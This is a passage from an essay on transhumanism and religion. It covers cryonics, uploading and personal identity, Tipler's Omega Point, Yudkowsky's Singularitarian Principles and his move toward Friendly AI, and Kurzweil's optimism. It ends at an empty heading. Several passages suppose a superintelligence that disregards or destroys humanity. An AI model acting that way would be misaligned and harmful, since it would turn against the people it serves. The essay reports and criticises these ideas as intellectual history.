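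The larger change was apparent by 2010, when More told a conference on transhumanism and spirituality in Salt Lake City that twenty years earlier he would probably have wanted to keep religion out of transhumanism. He had since met many religious people he liked, and he would rather they brought transhumanist ideas into their religion than not. He said he was perhaps becoming a "softie" in his old age. In the same talk, he compared the God of the Old Testament to a petulant child.

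## Afterlife, cryonics and the soul

In his reply to Burkhead, More called belief in an afterlife "an understandable rationalization in the face of extinction". Transhumanists hoped medicine and computing would provide what believers expected from God, and cryonics was the first attempt at this that people could buy.

Robert Ettinger's case for freezing the dead depended on the unusual view that people die by degrees. Doctors already revived patients whose hearts had stopped, so in his view, whether a death was final depended on what medicine could do at the time. He described a frozen body as "dead, but not very dead", in a passage that the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger quotes in *The Suspension of Death* (2010). Ettinger thought that only severe brain damage would make death permanent, but even then he hoped that someone might preserve a single cell, regrow the body from it, and restore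 the personality and memories "at least in coarse outline" from records such as diaries and photographs.

Ettinger expected revived people to wake in a golden age, with young bodies and greater abilities than before. Krüger compares this to the Christian resurrection, in which the dead also wait for a time and then rise in a nearly perfect form. He thinks the main difference is that cryonics has no moral element. People have to pay for it, but they don't have to repent or receive God's grace before waking up.

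### Ettinger's answer to believers

Ettinger did not ask his readers to give up their religion. Many of them wanted to know where the soul would be while the body was in the freezer. In an answer that former Alcor president Steve Bridge quotes in *Frozen Souls*, Ettinger pointed to children whom doctors had revived after they had apparently drowned in cold water. Nobody had worried about where those children's souls had been. Ettinger wrote that 300 years would be no harder for God than two and a half hours. He concluded that the churches had already accepted resuscitation as a way of prolonging life, and accepted that the apparent death was not real.

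This is a good answer to someone who thinks cryonics offends against the soul, but it doesn't show that the frozen are alive. Doctors know the children had not really died because the children woke up, and no one preserved by cryonics has yet been revived. Bridge, an atheist raised as a Christian, argues that if the frozen are really dead, God has already taken care of their souls, and they have lost nothing spiritually by trying.

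In 1967 Ettinger appealed to the churches for support in the magazine *The Christian Century*. He wrote that Christians who became immortal supermen would not be rebelling against God but becoming "his more effective tools". Krüger reports that no major Christian theologian answered the call, but at least one theologian, the Lutheran John Warwick Montgomery, did take it up. In *Cryonics and Orthodoxy*, published in *Christianity Today* in May 1968, he went through the likely objections and concluded, "I'm for cryonics." He would gladly have helped pay to revive C. S. Lewis. Montgomery considered Ettinger's outlook non-Christian, but argued that people can use any technique for God's glory or for their own. To Christians who might say that they should want to reach heaven quickly, he replied that St Paul had wanted to be with Christ but had chosen to stay on earth because people there needed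 him.

Joseph Sittler, a theologian in Chicago, called cryonics an "exalted form of madness". His objection, which did not involve souls, was that a human life belongs to its own time in history, so someone who woke up centuries later would have lost much of what made them a person. But emigrants and refugees also lose much of their setting, and few of them would rather have died.

Cryonics attracted mostly unbelievers. In a 1970s survey, members of cryonics societies tended to be nonreligious white men in their thirties who were more educated and more afraid of death than the average American. Linda Chamberlain, who co-founded Alcor, told Broadly, a Vice website, that she had been an atheist and had accepted that the dead just turn to dust. Then she read Ettinger and thought, "Holy Tamales! Maybe not!" Bridge admits that cryonics, along with ideas such as life extension and space travel,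 fills the space in his mind that religion used to fill.

### A gamble or a promise

More attributed some cryonicists' overconfidence to the same rationalisation that leads other people to believe in heaven, and he said the same of those who seemed certain they would live long enough to upload. Accounts of cryonics' prospects varied widely. On the dust jacket of the 1965 British edition of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the publisher called it "inevitable" that surgeons would one day be able to repair the damage. David Krieger called revival a "small but finite chance" in an answer reprinted in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues.

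An illustration with invented numbers may help here. Suppose that a revival needs five things to go right:

- The cryonics team preserves the brain well enough to keep the structures that hold memory and personality.
- The organisation keeps the body cold for as long as necessary.
- Civilisation survives.
- Someone develops the technology to repair the damage.
- People at that time choose to use it on this patient.

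If the five conditions are independent and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. For a 90% chance overall, each condition would need a chance of about 98%.

In practice, the conditions are correlated. A civilisation that survives and grows rich is also more likely to develop the technology and keep the freezers running, so the chance of success could be higher than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. But even if every step is likely, cryonics as a whole may still be unlikely to work.

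There is some evidence about the second condition. The Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, in January 1967. The blogger bheater recounts in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* that Bedford's is the only body frozen before 1974 that remains preserved. His capsule moved from one warehouse to another, and his son kept it for several years. When cryonicists examined the body in 1991, they found frozen blood and many fractures. The later organisations have lasted much better. Ettinger became the Cryonics Institute's 106th patient in 2011, and his mother and both his wives were already preserved there.

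Krieger thought that people should sign up for cryonics even if it had only a small chance of working, and supported this with a table borrowed from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. In the table, people live if they signed up and cryonics works, and are dead in every other case, so signing up cannot leave anyone worse off. Robert Munafo, who keeps the FAQ online, later added a note that this argument strongly resembles Pascal's Wager.

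Merkle's table leaves out the price, so it favours signing up whether the chance that cryonics works is 17% or one in a billion. In about 2009 the Cryonics Institute charged at least $28,000, and Alcor at least $150,000 for a whole body or $80,000 for a head. Someone deciding whether to pay that needs to know roughly how good the chance is and what else they could do with the money. Unlike Pascal's gambler, cryonicists can learn something about their odds, for example by looking at frozen tissue under a microscope. Someone who reads "inevitable" and stops worrying about death may well have faith in More's sense, but someone who pays for a 3% chance and believes that it is 3% does not.

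### Whether a copy would be the same person

If surgeons thaw and repair a patient's brain, the patient wakes with the brain they had before. It is much less clear that the patient has come back if surgeons instead regrow a body from one cell and fill in the memories from diaries. Evan Cooper, who published a book in 1962 about freezing the dead, thought a person was like a computer program, which someone could restore at any time given enough information about its original state.

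In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) named this view pattern identity. It holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in their head and body, and that they survive as long as that process continues, whatever it runs on. "The rest is mere jelly," Moravec wrote. He contrasted this with body identity, the view that a person survives only if the material of their body does.

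Moravec tested the two views on an imaginary matter transmitter. The machine scans a traveller, takes her apart atom by atom, and sends a signal from which a receiver builds an exact duplicate out of new atoms. The machine kills her if body identity is right, but transports her if pattern identity is right. If two receivers pick up the signal, two duplicates step out, each remembering her life. Moravec held that they are one person at first, just as a sentence printed in many books is one sentence, and become two people as they have different experiences. On his view, destroying one duplicate immediately would kill nobody, but destroying one after a year would be murder.

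This leads to a contradiction if pattern identity means being literally the same person. If both duplicates, a year later, are the woman who entered the transmitter, then they are the same person as each other, but Moravec says they are not. The British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping connections of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later, and someone could have it with two future people at once. Max More developed Parfit's account in his 1995 doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*, which he posted online in 2014. In the first chapter, he wrote that he was not "something ontologically separable" from these psychological connections. He then used five thought experiments to ask what must cause the connections for them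 to count.

Copying is harder to accept when the original is still there. Suppose the scanner is harmless, and the woman is still on the table when her duplicate sits up across the room. A technician offers to kill her painlessly, since the world would lose only a minute of memories. On Moravec's view she should hardly mind. He wrote that fear of death in someone with a recent backup would be "an evolutionary hangover" from the time when each person had only one copy. He may be right, but most people who want to upload want to avoid being the woman on the table, and pattern identity helps them only if they come to believe that her death is unimportant.

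Gradual replacement seems to avoid the problem. In Moravec's version, a robot surgeon models a clump of about 100 neurons on a computer and gives the patient a button that switches between the clump and the model. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind runs on the computer. Krieger preferred this kind of uploading because it involves no break in consciousness and no duplicate.

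The button proves very little, because if the model sends the same signals as the clump, the patient will report no difference even if something has gone missing. Keith Wiley, who defends uploading, points out in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, an article for the transhumanist think tank IEET, that gradual replacement also moves the mind in jumps, because each artificial neuron sits near the one it replaces. A surgeon could also save the old neurons and reassemble them, which would create a duplicate. Anyone who thinks copying a brain all at once kills the person therefore has to explain why copying it gradually doesn't.

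### The soul under another name

The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in a guest post on a New Atlantis blog that believers in uploading deny the soul and then bring it back under names such as "pattern" and "essence". Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist philosopher, told Gubrud that he "would love to be uploaded" but had concluded that it would not work. Hopkins thought that people who hope for uploading treat the mind as "the functional equivalent of a soul".

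Gubrud argued that transferring information means measuring one object and changing another to match, so nothing leaves the first object. Uploading would therefore make a copy of a brain, and any plausible method would take the original apart. For Moravec to describe this as a person moving into a computer, something would have to move from the brain to the computer, and Gubrud thought this could only be a soul. He was not reassured that Moravec's patient would feel nothing, since someone standing next to a bomb also dies too fast to feel anything.

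Moravec had already conceded part of this. He wrote that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", because a mind that people could copy between machines would have an identity apart from any of them. But his pattern differs from the soul of Christian tradition, which is single and outlives the body. The pattern cannot exist without something physical to carry it, a blow to the head can damage it, and an engineer could duplicate it. A pattern can also move between physical carriers without being supernatural, as a melody does when someone records it from a piano.

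One of Gubrud's readers gave the usual physicalist reply in the comments, asking why we don't become different people if the body constantly replaces the proteins in its cells. Gubrud answered that each of us is a single body, continuous from birth to death, and that "there is no deeper fact" behind our notion of personal identity.

This answer brings Gubrud closer to More and Parfit than he seems to have realised. If there is no deeper fact, two people can agree about everything that physically happened in an upload and still disagree about whether to call it survival. Gubrud cares about the continuity of the body, and More about the continuity of the mind. Gubrud's accusation holds against transhumanists who expect that they themselves, in some further sense, will wake up in the machine, as many people who hope to upload probably do, but not against those who want only a successor with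 the right memories and character. James Hughes, a transhumanist and past president of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity* (2013) that transhumanists had yet to address the case against a lasting self.

### Raising the people who have already died

Cryonics and uploading do nothing for the billions of people who died before anyone could offer them. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, taught that children owe their lives to their parents, and that humanity's common task was to meet this obligation by using science to resurrect every ancestor. He believed that people had to carry out the resurrection Christ had promised. Mormon transhumanists have since reached the same idea from their own tradition.

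Fedorov wanted people to resurrect the dead through their own efforts, without relying on a soul. But to bring back a particular person, scientists would have to know how that person's brain was arranged, and decay scatters the evidence. Even if physical processes never strictly destroy information, recovering a mind from a grave would be something like recovering a burned letter from its smoke.

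The American physicist Frank Tipler thought he had a way around this. In the preface to his book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he called theology a branch of physics and wrote that physicists could calculate the likelihood of the resurrection just as they calculate the properties of the electron. He took the name of his theory, the Omega Point, from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was drawing all minds toward a final unity in God.

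Tipler's Omega Point, which he identified with God, is the last moment of a universe that has stopped expanding and collapsed. He supposed that intelligent life would by then have spread everywhere and would steer the collapse so that the universe shrank faster in some directions than in others. This would create temperature differences, which would supply energy that grew without limit. Computers running on this energy could perform infinitely many steps before the end, and minds inside them would experience endless time. These minds could simulate every possible human being, including everyone who had ever lived, without needing to recover any lost information.

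Most physicists did not accept Tipler's theory. He had little reason to think that life would fill the universe and control its collapse, except that his theory required it. The cosmologist George Ellis dismissed the book as pseudoscience in a review for *Nature*. In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If that continues, there will be no collapse and no Omega Point. Tipler also needed pattern identity to be true, because otherwise his computers would produce only replicas of the dead.

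The Extropians were at least curious about "the physics of immortality", which The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) listed among the subjects their magazine covered. Few of them seem to have relied on the idea, and it fits badly with practical optimism. If the universe will resurrect everybody, nobody needs cryonics or research on ageing, and people can wait, which is what More accused Christians of doing.

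### Yudkowsky on his brother's death

Yehuda Yudkowsky died on 1 November 2004, at the age of nineteen. On 18 November his older brother Eliezer, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute four years earlier, announced the death on three transhumanist mailing lists. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that Yehuda had been "absolutely annihilated", "for no reason at all". Nobody identified the body for three days, so there was no chance of cryonics.

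Yudkowsky thought his brother's death was final because he held much the same view of the person that makes cryonics seem hopeful. If a person is a pattern in the brain, that person might still be revived if the brain is well preserved, but not once it has decayed. At the grave the following May, he wrote that nothing was left of his brother's self, there or anywhere, because "his brain's information is destroyed". Even if humanity came through the Singularity safely, he wrote, one of the people he loved would not be there.

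Yudkowsky's family were religious Jews. At Jewish funerals the mourners bless God as "the true judge", and he doubted that this comforted his parents. He believed he was coping better than they were, since he had only pain to deal with, while they also had to understand why a loving God had killed their son. He could be wrong about what they felt. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he still used death as his plainest example of something a good God would not allow. He criticized most atheists even more harshly than religion, because he thought they made worse excuses for death.

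In the account of his visit to the grave, Yudkowsky complained that religion allowed his relatives to grieve and "only forbids them to fight back". This repeats More's charge of passivity, and it is wrong about Judaism, because Jewish law puts saving a life above almost every other commandment. One of the people who answered the email, a religious man named Peter, accepted death as Yudkowsky would not, but this had not made him idle. He had worked with the dying for many years and attended 122 deaths. When his first wife died at 23, his grandfather told him that people can do nothing about dying but can ask what a death enables them to do for the world.

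Some other replies were more hopeful than Yudkowsky had been. Michael Dickey wrote that his goal in life was Fedorov's common task, which he admired despite its religious origin. Kip Werking suggested that if the universe conserves information, Yehuda was "still written in the fabric somewhere", but added that he preferred Yudkowsky's attitude because of the danger of false hopes. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that death might conceivably end in seven or eight years and probably would within thirty. But Yudkowsky, in an introduction for readers who were not transhumanists, wrote that he could not state as a fact that humanity would ever be free of death.

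He did keep the Jewish custom of giving to charity in memory of the dead, and donated $1,800 to the Singularity Institute. Jews often give in multiples of eighteen because the letters of the Hebrew word for "life" add up to that number. He suggested that people who objected to the institute give to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing. He wanted only condolences like that of Michael Wilson, who had said on hearing the news, "We shall have to work faster."

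Gareth Watkins's New Statesman article *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) connects Yudkowsky's later warnings about AI to an obsession with death. Yudkowsky's grief and anger in 2004 were intense, but at the time they made him want to reach superintelligence sooner, so they cannot by themselves explain why he later wanted everyone to stop building it.

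## The Singularity defined as a natural event

Nearly five years before his brother died, Yudkowsky described in *The Singularitarian Principles* what he thought people working toward superintelligence had in common, and he tried to keep religion out of the work. The extended edition, which he revised in April 2001, explains each principle at length.

Yudkowsky already knew how the Singularity looked to sceptics. In December 1996 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, complained to the Extropians list about "singularity-worship". He wrote that too many Extropians saw the Singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", and he thought this view had no more support than the claim that the dictatorship of the proletariat was inevitable. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, was distressed that the subject had taken over the list, and James Rogers called it an excuse not to do anything.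 Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, answered that he did not get his views from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He wanted people to create transhuman minds as soon as possible and let them handle everything else, and he couldn't see how this led to inactivity.

### Why the principles were not articles of faith

Yudkowsky first tried to define "Singularitarian" exactly, with tests strict enough to apply even to an AI, but he had to hedge most of his principles until they were no longer interesting. Four did not need such hedging, and he called them definitional. He called the other five descriptive, because they mostly described what Singularitarians tended to think.

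| Principle | Kind | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | The dream of superintelligence changes the people who take it seriously |
| Activism | Definitional | A Singularitarian acts to make the Singularity more likely |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | The Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology |
| Globalism | Definitional | A Singularitarian wants it for everyone and will share everyone's fate |
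| Apotheosis | Descriptive | It may allow endless growth for every human being |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | All of humanity has reason to share the goal |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Intelligence is the essence of morality |
| Independence | Descriptive | Each person holds the goal as their own and owes nobody obedience |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Singularitarians do not try to suppress other people's technologies |

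Yudkowsky wrote that these principles "surely are not articles of faith". People could challenge most of them, or renounce them entirely, and still be Singularitarians. Becoming one was a personal decision, and he claimed no particular authority over what the word meant. Someone might also show that a descriptive principle was false without weakening the case for creating a superintelligence, whereas disproving the resurrection would almost certainly weaken the case for Christianity.

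He was stricter about Ultratechnology and Globalism, which he wanted everyone to treat as necessary. Much like churches that have written creeds, he also hoped the document would solidify people's commitments and, to some extent, "shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme".

But Yudkowsky's requirements were mostly about conduct. An earlier definition described a Singularitarian as someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. He changed this to someone who acts to bring it about, and suggested a scale on which helping when a chance came up counted for 25%, looking for chances 50%, and planning and creating them 80%. Someone who felt certain that the Singularity was coming but did nothing about it was not a Singularitarian. This answers Rogers's complaint only by definition, since belief in the Singularity could still make people idle, and Yudkowsky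 would just not call them Singularitarians. He admitted that for many of his readers, activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

The principle of Independence was meant to keep Singularitarians from dividing into leaders and followers. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three want the Singularity for themselves and are using one another to get it. If every other Singularitarian died, the last one would carry on alone. Yudkowsky warned that this principle might reflect his personal philosophy more than the other principles did.

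Some Extropians wanted something closer to a creed. In October 2000, Elaine Walker told the list that she had made an older version of the Extropian Principles part of her life and found them easy to chant. Yudkowsky recommended his own principles to her, though he noticed when he looked through them that they needed revision.

### Technology, magic and fate

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, which he described as doing "something really cool by pressing a button", Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He admitted that the difference between natural and mystical is not always clear, so he borrowed a test from readers of science fiction and fantasy. By this test, an act is technology if someone does it by pressing a button and magic if they do it by chanting a spell.

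He then applied the distinction to causes. An event is natural, in his sense, if it happens because people make it happen. He excluded events that happen because they morally ought to, and events destined to happen whatever anyone does. He also excluded wisdom alone, because he thought a greater-than-human mind would need better hardware than a human brain, and a new personal philosophy does not improve anyone's hardware.

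Yudkowsky first told believers that their religious views were fine as long as they kept quiet about them, then decided that a "gag order" might be too strong. He preferred that they mention the religious meaning of the Singularity at most once, but he insisted that religious beliefs not affect the "engineering details".

Yudkowsky was mainly trying to protect the word "Singularity", not to argue that religion is false. He wrote that if he were convinced he had found a magical ritual for creating an AI, he would perform it "in a flash", though judging from history he did not expect one to work. He expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies", and he thought that people easily distort or hijack an idea this powerful. He did not succeed in protecting the word, and later wrote on his website that it had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it.

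A Christian programmer who expects the first superintelligence to set off Armageddon can be a Singularitarian if she treats the two as separate events, with the natural one triggering the religious one. Yudkowsky asked people who want Armageddon itself to call themselves "Armageddonists". The programmer's belief may be hard to keep out of her work, though. If she is sure that God has already decided how the world ends, she has less reason to check what the machine will do once it is running. Engineers decide what to guard against based partly on what they expect to happen, so a belief about the outcome can affect a design even if nobody mentions it.

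A religious believer might also fail the test of Globalism. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that anyone's fate after the Singularity would depend on their convictions, because ideological differences would affect forces that large no more than ripples in a pond affect a tidal wave. A Singularitarian could believe that everyone would become a god, or even that everyone would die, but had to be willing to share the fate of the majority. A believer who expects heaven for herself and hell for most other people does not meet this condition, which leaves no room for divine judgement or any reward for having believed.

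A technopagan, who mixes magic with computing, has an easier time. Yudkowsky wrote that technopagans had every right to help, and that Singularitarians would more readily forgive mystical talk from someone who hacked Linux in their spare time. If a programmer blesses the server and then writes good code, the code works for ordinary reasons, but she breaks the rule if she performs a ritual instead of fixing a bug.

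Her case also shows that the button is a poor test. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 story "The Nine Billion Names of God", Tibetan monks lease a computer to print every possible name of God, because they believe the universe will end when the list is complete. They press buttons, but they expect magic to follow. The better test is whether each step would still cause the next if the names meant nothing. Yudkowsky seems to have had this in mind when he ruled out "morally valent effects", meaning effects that happen because they would be good or deserved.

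The rule is hardest to apply to an atheist who thinks the Singularity is inevitable. Yudkowsky excluded the view that it is "the inevitable destiny of humanity for moral reasons", so an atheist who believes that history must end well also breaks the rule. But some people think the Singularity is inevitable for causal reasons. Vinge thought that competition would bring it about if it was possible. Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survived another thousand years, someone would eventually build a superintelligence, whatever safeguards were in place.

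Yudkowsky's definition of "natural" doesn't handle inevitable events well. The next solar eclipse will happen whatever anyone does, yet it is entirely natural. An atheist who expects the Singularity as he expects an eclipse has no mystical belief, although he fails the test of Activism if he only waits for it. Yudkowsky had reason to exclude a different belief, that something will happen because it is good. This is a secular form of providence, and few atheists of the time classed it with magic.

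### Apotheosis, which could never be a promise

Yudkowsky ruled out divine judgement and fate but kept nearly everything that believers hope for from God. Under the principle of Apotheosis, which means becoming godlike, he described the Singularity as a chance at "the Grand Prize, the true Utopia", in which every human being might keep growing in mind and strength of personality forever. He listed the evils he was working to end, from child abuse and illiteracy to old age and tyranny, and said he wanted to end all of them permanently.

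He also wrote, "It's not a promise. It can never be a promise." He warned that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people, in which case they might break us up for spare atoms. He said he could not show an abused child any evidence of powerful forces that care. He could say only that some people care and were trying to build the power to help. This plainly rejects providence, but a few lines earlier, after admitting that people may so far have lacked the knowledge and power to win, he had written that "we will have that knowledge and that power", which sounds much like a promise.

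Yudkowsky worked partly because he wanted unhappy people to know that someone was trying to end their suffering. He wrote that he could look any starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye, and that he felt none of the usual background guilt of living in a rich country, because all it took was to "try to help save the world". But the cancer patient can do almost nothing to bring about the Singularity, so if she takes comfort from Yudkowsky's work, she is relying on someone else to rescue her. Max More had called that faith, although she would at least be relying on people who existed and were trying.

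Yudkowsky also refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against the "ultimate good", if there was such a thing. He thought that if superintelligences decided to destroy humanity, they might be right, and that people clever enough to understand the reasons would agree and commit suicide. Under Solidarity he considered a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which every human dies. He found this far less attractive than Apotheosis, but less pointless than dying of old age, because people would have died creating something better.

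A believer who accepts that God may have reasons for taking her life thinks similarly. She trusts God because she believes he is good. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think a superintelligence would be good, and for several years he believed he had one.

### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

In the Principles, Yudkowsky wrote that for him "intelligence is the essence of morality". He argued that people in every earlier age would have got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the necessary arguments. He believed he would have got everything wrong himself without what he had learned in the previous five years, and he assumed that at least as much remained to be discovered. By this reasoning, if our species is too young to know how to choose, we should want a mind that can find out.

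This is a good reason to think a superintelligence would know more about morality than we do, if there is anything to know, but it gives us little reason to think the superintelligence would act on that knowledge. A successful swindler, for example, may understand trust better than his victims do and use that understanding to cheat them.

Yudkowsky used the principle better when he applied it to himself. He admitted he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. He would keep his sense of humour, let the judgment "That's stupid" overrule any ideology, and not place even his devotion to intelligence above intelligence itself.

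Yudkowsky's trust in intelligence began partly in an argument about religion. As a child he tried to reason with his parents about Judaism, and they told him that logic has limits and that he would understand when he had more experience. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls concluding that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. By eleven he was nearly an atheist. When someone later objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, and asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he thought this was another case of playing down intelligence. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so it seemed obvious to him that a greater intelligence would work out better ones.

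He made a more careful argument in the 1996 thread. He and others used Vinge's word "Powers" for superintelligences, and Damien Sullivan had asked why a Power should value human lives. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," Sullivan wrote. Yudkowsky replied the same day, roughly as follows:

- A mind justifies most of its goals by other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
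- In people these chains end in goals that came from evolution or upbringing, which have no justification of their own.
- A proper end to the chain would be a goal that justifies itself. This would be the Meaning of Life, and because it depends on nothing else, it would be the same for every mind.
- A Power would question all its goals, look for the Meaning of Life, and act on it.

He concluded, "So yeah, the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off," and asked whether that was now "sufficiently atheist for you".

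Yudkowsky compared the Meaning of Life to the First Cause. The First Cause argument for God's existence holds that every event has a cause, so the series must begin with something that has none. Both arguments have the same weakness. A chain of reasons may stop at an itch or at a love of one's children, and nothing in Yudkowsky's argument shows that a self-justifying goal exists. His argument also does not answer Sullivan, because a meaning that holds for every mind might still give human beings the role of the chicken. Yudkowsky believed that human lives have meaning, but he said that this belief was "not all faith" and that the rest of his reasoning was unpublished. Later that month Hara Ra, another list member, remarked that the thread became theology if "God" replaced "Powers".

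Yudkowsky had also admitted he could not rule out Powers without ethics. Whether a Power obeyed the Meaning of Life would depend on how far it could redesign itself. He thought any Power clever enough to threaten humanity would obey it, but called this "just my professional opinion".

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence even if nobody knew whether life had a meaning, which he reconstructs from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. Let *p* be the chance that life has a meaning, and let *B* and *N* be the value, in that case, of building a superintelligence and of not building one. The expected gain from building is then *p* × (*B* − *N*). If *B* is larger than *N*, building is the better choice whether *p* is 90% or 1%.

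The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on *B* being larger than *N*. Yudkowsky assumed it was, because he thought a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. He left out the possibility that a superintelligence might not care what was right, in which case *B* could be far worse than *N*. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky describes his mistake as assuming that whatever argument could compel any mind at all must be what people mean by "right".

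### How Friendly AI unsettled the belief

Yudkowsky's early belief that a moral truth would move any mind that discovered it, whatever its programmers had done, did not fit the principle of Ultratechnology, though he was slow to notice. The belief comes close to saying that a good outcome will happen because it is good. When he started a mailing list for Singularitarians, he posted a charter under the heading *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that excluded ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle, because he wanted to get on with practical work. But if a superintelligence might not be good by default, then what it would value was a practical question, and probably the most important one.

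Yudkowsky changed his mind over several months. In September 2000 he was still telling the Extropians that "all else being equal, it should be friendly". By November he was writing a long treatment of Friendly AI, a superintelligence designed to have goals that are good for people. He now admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about the subject, because he had taken objective morality as the default and had been thinking "in morally valent terms". He believed he could now phrase everything strictly in terms of cause and effect, and was applying to his own belief the standard he had set for believers in Armageddon.

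In January 2001 Yudkowsky listed what he had changed his mind about. He used to think that making a superintelligence friendly would take no additional effort, and now thought that it might. He had also decided that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity, and had moved its expected date from 2025 to 2008.

In the Principles, as revised that April, Yudkowsky recalled having been sure that a superintelligence would be "super-ethical", which he still considered probably true. He had also been sure that its ethics would take the form of kindness and love, but he now marked this as unknown. The second belief matters more to anyone hoping to survive, because a perfectly ethical mind might still conclude that the world would be better without people. With Friendly AI, designers could aim for kindness without knowing whether a superintelligence would otherwise be kind. That made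 Apotheosis "definitely a possibility", but it also made everyone's future depend on whether the designers succeeded.

Even then, he wanted a Friendly AI to equal or exceed people at moral philosophy, so that it could correct its programmers' mistakes rather than simply inherit their moral views. He still believed that an intelligent mind would discover what was good, but no longer assumed that intelligence would make it kind. He later gave up the rest of the early belief too, and in a list of theses that Caplan (2016) quotes, he states that "AIs are not automatically nice".

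In the January post he also named one of the views he had held since he first heard the word "Singularity", that "there is no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity". This had made sense when he expected any superintelligence to do the right thing. Now that a friendly one might take extra work, it was true only if somebody did that work correctly.

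## Providence and the belief that the future must turn out well

A secular belief in providence can begin when someone loses her faith in God. While she believed that a good God governs the world, she had an obvious reason to think that history would not end in ruin. She may still expect this after she stops believing, because few people check which of their hopes for the future depended on God.

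Max More had officially ruled out belief in providence, since practical optimism meant not relying on an outside rescuer. But people cannot easily tell whether their own optimism comes from evidence or from a feeling that nothing can go too badly wrong. Ray Kurzweil is a good test case because he offered more evidence for his optimism than most.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technical progress speeds up because people use the results of each stage to produce the next. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thought had been speeding up in the same way. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the big changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Technology speeds up further once it becomes profitable, because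 people then put more money and effort into it.

His best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. In that time, engineers went through five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. As each kind approached its limits, another replaced it.

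Kurzweil also estimated that the overall pace of progress was doubling every ten years. If each decade counts at its final rate, the twenty-first century brings 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, which is the figure he gave. A continuous calculation gives about 15,000, but the difference hardly affects his point. He used "the Singularity" to mean change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of history. Greater-than-human intelligence was part of this, but he put more weight on acceleration than Vinge had. J. R. Molloy posted a version of the essay to the Extropians list that February, in case it disappeared from the web.

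A critic writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) that Kurzweil took his law to prove that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". Four successful changes of hardware are decent evidence that there will be a fifth, but they aren't a law of nature. Even if Kurzweil was right about the whole curve, it measures only how much computing a thousand dollars will buy, and someone could accept it and still expect the machines to kill everybody.

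Kurzweil needed a second argument to show that more computing would lead to a good future, and he gave a short one. He argued that the new intelligence would derive from human designs and that people would merge with it, so "our civilization will remain human". To people who preferred not to merge, the superhuman minds would seem to be "transcendent servants", and looking after these people would use only a trivial part of the minds' ability.

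This is much weaker than Kurzweil's case about computers. A virus engineered in a laboratory also derives from a biological design, and that doesn't make it safe. The low cost of looking after us would make it easy for generous minds to do so, but it doesn't explain why they would be generous. People could save many endangered beetles for a tiny share of their income, and mostly they don't. Kurzweil also wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control". Expecting progress to serve us even after we lose control of it is much like a believer's trust in God.

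Kurzweil did see dangers. He agreed with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had written a bleak article for *Wired*, that the technologies Joy feared were feasible, but he rejected Joy's proposal to give up the research. Kurzweil's *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* grants that the perils are significant and argues that people should learn to harness technology because they can't simply relinquish it. His *The Singularity Is Near* calls the coming era "neither utopian nor dystopian". He was not certain of a good outcome, but he seems to have treated it as the default, with much less evidence than he had gathered on the growth of computing.

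Bostrom wrote in 2005 that transhumanism does not entail technological optimism. He shared most of Kurzweil's hopes but did not assume they would come true. He thought people might misuse future technologies badly enough to end intelligent life, and that preventing this took priority over everything else. He still wanted the technologies soon, because about 150,000 people die every day without the chance to become posthuman.

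### How Yudkowsky lost his trust in the future

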